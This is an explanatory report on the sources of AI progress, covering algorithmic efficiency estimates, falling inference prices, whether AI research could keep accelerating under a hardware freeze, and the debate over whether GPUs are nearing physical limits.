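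By this method, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated an efficiency gain from algorithms of about 22,000-fold. Training computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, so algorithms account for roughly 42 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A second analysis, based on how much each factor improved the predicted scores, estimated the algorithms' share at 5 to 40 percent.

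The total gain is much less certain than the trend. Compounded over nine years, the confidence interval runs from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues also warned that their data contain no direct example of a gain as large as 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold.

A more basic problem is that newer models tended to have both better algorithms and more computation, so a statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Whitfill's argument that correcting for this bias could make the estimated gain about ten times smaller.

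### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out where the gain came from. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer or better choice | What it affects | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The nonlinear function in the feed-forward step | 1.17 |
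| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model represents the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| Normalizing before each step instead of after it | How the model keeps its numbers in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for updating weights | 1.67 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | The size of the updates as training goes on | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes made since 2017 at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, compared with the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of recurrent network before 2017, and measured a gain of 7.9 times, compared with an expected 21.7.

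Components may work best with others of their own time, as a Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. If so, swapping single parts exaggerates how much each new part improved the whole. Some improvements were too hard to test at this size. Adding rough figures from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

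### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain may appear only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss no model can avoid, and fitted the rest to the training computation C:

- transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows. To reach a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Given the two models' scaling exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. As computation grew, old-style and modern transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the changes made to the transformer since 2017 showed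 no such growing advantage.

The second gain that depends on scale came from a better balance between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional computation into larger models. With 100 times the computation, a developer following their formula would use about 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as many tokens. For the same increase, the Chinchilla study of 2022 recommended increasing both about tenfold. The older formula becomes less efficient as training runs grow, because it makes models too big for the amount of text they are trained on.

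Gundlach and colleagues extended both effects to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times the reconstructed total. The difference could come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in either figure.

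The extrapolation spans a factor of about 65,000 in compute, from the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations that the largest transformer in these experiments took, by the rule of thumb for training, to the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The figure for model size and data is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that developers followed the 2020 recipe. More careful tuning might also help the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. The finding that two changes dominate is more reliable than the total, because it held throughout these tests.

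### Why hardware deserves part of the credit

At 10¹⁶ operations, the same set of improvements gives only about a 20-fold gain. The other factor of 168 appears when a developer uses them with 1.3 million times as much computation. This part of the gain has no natural division between algorithms and computation, because the added computation would have achieved much less without the transformer, and most of the transformer's advantage would not have appeared without that computation.

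The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model used as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more computation. The transformers' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer, which means no progress over time. A forecast that extends the 63 percent trend therefore assumes that training runs will keep growing, even if it appears to be about algorithms alone.

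Hardware affects algorithmic progress in another way that these studies don't measure. They count operations, but a developer pays for time on a chip. The saving in chip time is:

compute-equivalent gain × new utilization ÷ old utilization

Suppose a new method halves the number of operations but runs at 5 percent utilization, while the old one runs at 40 percent. Its compute-equivalent gain is 2, yet training takes four times as long. Conversely, FlashAttention made attention faster without reducing the operations the model requires, so it adds nothing to the compute-equivalent gain. Mamba-2's speedup over Mamba came largely from moving work into the matrix units, which also doesn't show up in a count of operations. For the same reason, the figures above probably understate the transformer's practical advantage over LSTMs on GPUs, because transformers can process all the tokens of a text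 in parallel.

Utilization can stay steady even when developers have made a lot of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping chips busy takes constant work as the chips get faster and developers divide models among more of them. Without that work, much of the improvement in peak speed would have been wasted.

Estimates of hardware progress also depend on the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues compare the 22,000-fold estimate with Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years, or grow 32-fold per decade. But the transformer could benefit from the roughly 500-fold speedup in Dally's figures, while a method that couldn't use matrix units would have missed most of that speedup.

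### The falling cost of a given result

By 2026, researchers had enough price data to measure what users pay for a given level of ability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study for Epoch AI that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

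The decline was faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold per year, than in games, at 7- to 10-fold. It was also fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the early drop may therefore come from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

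Chips improved much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly purchased AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The long-term rate is similar. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016. An older Epoch AI study found that the performance per dollar of GPUs used in machine-learning research doubled every 2.07 years, or grew about 40 percent a year.

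Chip improvement of 49 percent a year accounts for about 16 percent of a 13-fold yearly fall in cost, measured on a logarithmic scale. The range for chip improvement puts this share at 12 to 20 percent. The other factors together would have to cut costs almost ninefold each year.

This probably understates the contribution of hardware. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak rate by the number of bits it works with, so a chip that does four-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones scores the same at either precision. If a provider moved from 16-bit to four-bit numbers over three years, that would add a factor of about 1.6 per year and raise hardware's share to about a third, though some of that gain would be due to software, which has to keep the model accurate at four bits. Peak arithmetic is also a poor measure of decode performance, which depends on memory. In Epoch AI's *Our latest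 work*, the capacity to run AI agents recently outpaced peak arithmetic by a factor of about 1.8 in a year. If performance per dollar outpaced it by as much, hardware would explain almost 40 percent of the fall in costs.

### Competition, algorithms and the choice of price index

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of falling AI prices using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices fell faster across all models, including closed ones, than across open-weight models alone, and the researchers attributed the difference to competition. They then divided the open-weight decline by an estimate of how much cheaper hardware had become and credited the remainder to algorithms. The table shows the result for models that offered the best performance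 for their price.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms and everything else | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The last row includes better training data, mixture of experts, better kernels and distillation. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks, so the fall in benchmark prices may overstate how much cheaper general ability has become. The data are also sparse, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the open-weight decline on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2- to 9.6-fold per year.

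*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower price decline. Its quality-adjusted index covers 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, rather than only the cheapest model at each score. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Removing benchmarks that models might have seen in training changed the index by 0.49 log points a year but barely changed the ranking of models.

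The choice of measure changes how important chips appear:

| Measure of falling cost | Yearly factor | Share explained by 49% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 16% |
| Best value on GPQA Diamond (*The Price of Progress*) | 5.3 | 24% |
| Quality-adjusted prices across the market (Zhu) | 2.1 | 55% |

The first two measures track the best offers available, so they are more useful for judging what the technology makes possible. Zhu's index better reflects how prices changed across the market, where many customers use models that are neither the newest nor the cheapest for their quality.

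### What pays for new records

These price declines apply to abilities that some model already has, while setting a new record has become more expensive. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Holding the cost of running the test constant roughly halves the rate at which scores improved among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond.

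Training computation also grows because developers spend more. It grows fivefold a year, and if chips account for a factor of 1.49, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year to supply the rest. This fits Epoch AI's estimates that spending on computation grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

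If algorithms still improved at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, about 2.7-fold per year, effective training computation would grow more than 13-fold annually. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending would account for about 47 percent of that growth, algorithms for 38 percent and better chips for 15 percent. The algorithmic share is the least certain because the estimate uses data that end in 2023 and includes gains that appear only because training runs keep growing.

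## Could AI keep improving if the hardware stopped improving?

Suppose AI companies could get no more chips and no better ones, but continued their research and gave AI a growing share of it. The largest training runs would stop growing, unless developers let them run for longer. Effective training computation would then grow only as fast as algorithms improve, which Ho and colleagues estimated at about 2.7-fold a year. But researchers also need chips to find better algorithms, so a hardware freeze could slow that progress too.

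### How much computation does a new method take to develop?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper. He also estimated the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations need many chips for a short time. Nine of the 36, mostly ways to divide training among chips, took a negligible number of operations.

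Researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if a rule had limited them to either the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or eight H100s. The table gives some examples.

| Innovation | Operations in the original paper | Within the GPT-2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Yes |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | Yes |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
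| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 1.1 × 10²³ | No |
| FP8 training | 1.1 × 10²³ | No |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | No |

The limit would have allowed the transformer, by most estimates the most valuable innovation of its period. But it would have ruled out Chinchilla's result and several of the methods that let DeepSeek manage with restricted chips. The half of the innovations it excluded was therefore at least as important as the half it allowed, apart from the transformer.

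Barnett's totals are only a rough guide to what each discovery required. They leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the true totals were higher. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, and might have reached the same results with fewer.

A freeze would also be much milder than either limit, because companies would keep all the chips they have. The computation used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 B200 chips could perform in 13 days at 40 percent utilization.

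### Do results from small experiments hold for large models?

The first transformer experiments used little compute, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that most of the transformer's advantage appears only in much larger training runs. Small experiments can therefore greatly understate a method's value or miss it altogether. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory during decoding. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

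Josephson's team trained a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million weights, to see which improvements work without much computation. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5, meaning they helped about as much as using 3.5 times the computation. Josephson estimates that the transformer's gain is 10 to 50 times in large runs, and guesses that methods that need large-scale computation account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain so far. The team's paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), concludes that export controls may slow AI progress but can't fully prevent it.

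DeepSeek-V3's final training run took less than a tenth as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 405B's, but Josephson notes that the most important methods behind this reduction work best at large scale. A developer with only a few chips would have gained less from them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out an extreme case of this dependence:

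capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until training runs grow, so a freeze on hardware would eventually stop progress. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the limit may be less strict in practice. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If they knew that runs would stay the same size, they would look for methods that get more out of that size, as some academic laboratories already do.

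### When can more researchers make up for fixed computing power?

Once AI can do the research, a hardware freeze would limit experiments much more than research labour. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI with expert-level research skills will cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models goes to AI researchers, and a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

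How much all this labour would help depends on how well it can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power K and research labour L have equal weight, the amount of effective research is:

research = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L). Setting today's K and L to 1 gives 1 unit of research. With ten times the labour and the same computing power, the result is 2 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 1.82. With unlimited labour, it is 2. The same arithmetic applies to a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, where instant thinking would only halve the total time.

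When σ is 2, the formula becomes (½√K + ½√L)², which has no upper limit. The table shows how many times faster research gets when labour grows and computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No ceiling |

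The ceiling limits the speed of research, not how capable AI can become. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, AI would keep improving, at first up to twice as fast as before. But new ideas tend to get harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, a constant research effort might produce one doubling after a year, the next after two more years and the third after another four.

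### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by greatly increasing computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that a freeze on chips puts no ceiling on research.

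Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, because larger models may need larger experiments. The price of a FLOP fell, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

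The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu estimated some of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they also assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. That figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. A constant error would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

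### Could software progress speed itself up?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives the most optimistic account of how AI could keep improving if hardware did not. Once AI can do all AI research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. Progress could then accelerate on fixed hardware, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

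If hardware stopped improving, whether AI progress sped up or slowed down would depend on the returns to research, r. Doubling research input multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce improves software enough to more than double the workforce again, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, AI still improves, but more and more slowly.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles, from the number of published papers and the rate of software progress in three fields. Its central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, so doubling the research input would make software 2.3 to 3.7 times as efficient. The 90 percent interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but it extends below 1 for computer vision and reinforcement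 learning.

Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. In their calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be 512 times as efficient and progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

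But this calculation assumes that research needs only labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power contributes about two thirds of research input at a leading laboratory. If computing power stays fixed and the elasticity is 1, only a third of the measured r remains, which cuts the range from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, each later one then takes 46 percent longer than the one before, and nine doublings take more than 23 years instead of 17 months. Chan and colleagues add that the measured r is probably too high for a freeze, because it includes gains that depended on training runs getting larger.

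Training time is another obstacle. In the fast calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth about 16 days, while a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round takes three months, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it remains finite. Developers can shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, though nobody knows how much time either could save.

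### Are experiments really the bottleneck?

Economists' estimates for other industries suggest that fixed equipment is a serious limit. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment of 0.7, which would allow AI research to become at most six times as fast. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research because the studies cover situations in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

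Davidson's most important point is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability on the same chips. But the largest models also become more capable, so experiments that have to stay close to them must improve too. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by the same factor in both cases, so the company can run only as many of these experiments as before.

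Davidson answers that researchers may not need experiments of that size. For a decade the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson accepts this but points out that "small" experiments have grown too, and that dozens or hundreds of H100s provide far more computation than researchers had a few years ago. A freeze would end that growth, but it would also stop the largest training runs from growing, so small experiments would not fall further behind them. This record therefore doesn't show that a freeze would make experiments less informative.

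A comment under Davidson's article challenges the view that computing power and research labour are poor substitutes, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is low. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on computing power. This argument counts against the claim that raw computing power limits progress, but it is weaker against the claim that the number of near-frontier experiments does, because that number has changed much less.

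Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so computing power would matter little at first but could become a limit later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training computation could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### How strong is the feedback loop in 2026?

By August 2026, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale.

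Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive after a rise of roughly 16 points on the index, a gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but that the gain per point seems to be rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the self-improvement loop needs. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will slow the loop. It also has to become more efficient, or the fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over those tasks. On both measures, a return above 1 is enough. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

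Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, which may be the tightest limits under a freeze, so 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient.

AI agents also seem better at finding easy improvements than at finding further ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, if an operation already runs at half the hardware's limit, AI-written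 kernels can at most double its speed.

Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. A full version of that test would need a training run as large as those of the leading companies.

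## Are digital chips close to a limit that would stop AI progress?

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that something like a hardware freeze is already close. He developed widely used methods for running models in short number formats. Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month that AI systems use only a small part of what existing chips can do.

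### Dettmers's argument

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything people can. Dettmers's case that scaling won't lead there has five premises:

1. Computation is physical. To do useful arithmetic, a chip has to bring data together from different places, and moving the data costs more than the arithmetic.
2. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper much faster than they improve memory. A chip maker could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but memory could not supply it with data.
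3. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, circuits that fetch data independently, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
4. Each equal step in AI ability takes exponentially more resources. GPUs used to improve fast enough to absorb this growth, but now developers have to pay for it.
5. Better design of racks and data centres still helps, but will run out in 2026 or 2027.

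Dettmers concludes that further scaling will become physically infeasible within one or two years. He thinks a superintelligent AI could not get around this limit because the transformer and the software that serves it are also close to their physical optimum.

Caches, which store recently used data on a chip, illustrate the first premise. Large and small caches use the same kind of memory cell, but large ones are slower because data has farther to travel. Memory fills an area, so a cache with four times the capacity is about twice as wide.

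Part of Dettmers's essay is about physical labour, which he counts as part of AGI, rather than expert-level intellectual work. He expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. That could be true even if AI matched the best human researchers. When he and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommended using AI agents for real work, so they disagreed mainly about how much further the technology can go.

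### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Three of the six features in the third premise are too old to explain gains after 2018. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs got HBM and 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The paper fits trends to the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025.

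| Yearly growth | Per GPU | Per dollar | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 69% | 37% | 55% |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 6% | 19% |

The 37 percent figure is calculated from the growth in speed and a 23 percent yearly rise in price. At these rates, a dollar buys about 300 times as much arithmetic after 18 years, but less than three times as much memory bandwidth.

A single trend for the whole period can't show whether progress slowed after 2018. But Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, by which time every leading GPU already had tensor cores and HBM. The estimate also excludes gains from shorter number formats. Performance per dollar therefore did not peak in 2018, at least for arithmetic. Dettmers is closer to the truth about memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic during decode.

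Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicted that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ single-precision (32-bit) operations per second. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. The H100's ordinary units, at 6.7 × 10¹³, are already near the lower figure, but Rubin's matrix units do 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format. The forecast may prove right about ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers have moved most of their work to matrix units and lower-precision numbers.

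Dettmers had made a similar forecast before. A reader commenting under *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* quotes him as writing that "all these physical boundaries will be hit within a couple of years".

### How much capacity goes unused?

Fu replies, as summarized in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often achieve only about 20 percent utilization, and inference often less than 10 percent. He also expects gains from training in FP4. He points out that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, and that results from clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs were not yet available. He thinks better co-design of software and hardware can improve performance by another order of magnitude.

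DeepSeek's published figures allow a check on the 20 percent. Its 2,048 GPUs trained on 273 billion tokens a day, at 250 billion operations per token:

273 × 10⁹ × 250 × 10⁹ ÷ (86,400 seconds × 2,048 GPUs) ≈ 386 trillion operations per second per GPU

This is 20 percent of the H800's peak in FP8 and 39 percent of its peak in BF16. DeepSeek mixed FP8 with longer formats, so the fairest figure is between the two.

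In practice, Nvidia GPUs can reach 80 to 85 percent of their peak, so perfect software could make such a run about four times as fast. In Nvidia's comparison, FP4 made pretraining 1.9 times as fast. Together, these improvements could make training almost eight times as fast, close to the order of magnitude Fu expects. But the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so an eightfold gain equals only about 15 months of growth. Developers can make this gain only once, just as they could add tensor cores only once.

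Low utilization during decode is weaker evidence of waste. In the earlier example of eight B200s serving Llama 3.1 405B with long conversations, arithmetic took only about 5 percent of each step even though the GPUs read memory at full speed, so better kernels couldn't raise that figure. Stanford's Hennessy (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that running many tasks in parallel hides memory latency but not limited memory bandwidth.

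Companies also choose how fully to use their chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* reports that DeepSeek ran very large batches and accepted slow answers to keep more of its chips for research. A company that promises fast answers has to leave more of its chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

Software can still use some of the idle arithmetic capacity by guessing tokens ahead. Suppose arithmetic takes 5 percent of a decode step. Checking three guesses along with the next token raises that share to about 20 percent, but the chip reads the weights and the cache only once. If two guesses are right, the step produces three tokens in nearly the same time.

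Nvidia used this method, with up to three guesses, in MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests. Software changes alone made the same GB300 hardware 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1 within six months, according to gentic.news' *Nvidia Claims MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with 288-GPU Blackwell Ultra Systems*. By Nvidia's figures, replacing the GB200 with the GB300 had increased speed by only 25 percent on the same kind of test. The software gain was smaller on Llama 3.1 405B, which ran 1.5 times as fast. Fu is therefore right that software could still add a lot of speed, even where memory was the main limit.

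### What Rubin improved

Nvidia's Rubin GPUs reached customers in 2026, so their results test Dettmers's claim that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. The table compares Rubin with the previous generation, the GB300.

| Test | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|
| Training seven different models | 1.4 to 2 times per GPU |
| Running DeepSeek-R1 | 1.75 times per GPU |
| Best result in MLPerf Inference v6.1 | 3.7 times the throughput |
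| Running agents on Kimi K3, at 50 or more tokens per second for each user | 11 times per kilowatt |
| Nvidia's own test with coding agents | Up to 30 times per megawatt |

The training results come from Nvidia (2026). In the largest test, 1,024 Rubin GPUs completed a DeepSeek-V3 training benchmark in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. The DeepSeek-R1 figure comes from dividing the totals in Nvidia's *AI Inference* by the number of GPUs, and the 3.7 figure comes from Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Koparkar (2026) reports the 30-fold gain in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on Blackwell.

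The elevenfold gain depends heavily on how fast answers must be. In the results Nvidia (2026) used, 32 Rubin GPUs served 1,024 requests at once, while 48 GB300s served 48. Each Rubin GPU therefore produced 28 times as many tokens per second, but it was also allotted 2.5 times as much power. The agents' contexts typically grew from about 30,000 tokens to 200,000 over a long session, which makes fast answers difficult on chips with less bandwidth. If users accepted slower answers, the GB300s could handle larger batches and the gap would probably narrow. MLCommons, which runs the tests, had not yet verified the Rubin result.

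Rubin is hardly more efficient than its predecessor, the B300, at BF16 arithmetic. It does 1.8 times as many BF16 operations per second, but its rated power is 1.6 to 2.1 times the 1,100 watts that Del Sozzo and colleagues give for the B300. On the same power figures, Rubin does 1.9 to 2.4 times as many FP8 operations per watt and has 15 to 47 percent more memory bandwidth per watt.

These figures partly support Dettmers. He expected further gains from better HBM, advanced packaging and rack-level design, which account for much of Rubin's advantage with agents. But a system that does several times as much useful work per kilowatt is a meaningful improvement, whichever part the gain comes from. His claim that the transformer is close to optimal also now looks wrong. DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, needs a tenth of its predecessor's KV cache for very long texts, so the older design was moving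 far more data than it had to.

### Did AI progress slow down in 2026?

Models improved faster than before in the year after the essay. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the record of 169 that GPT-6 Astra had set about two months earlier. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the new record was well above the trend.

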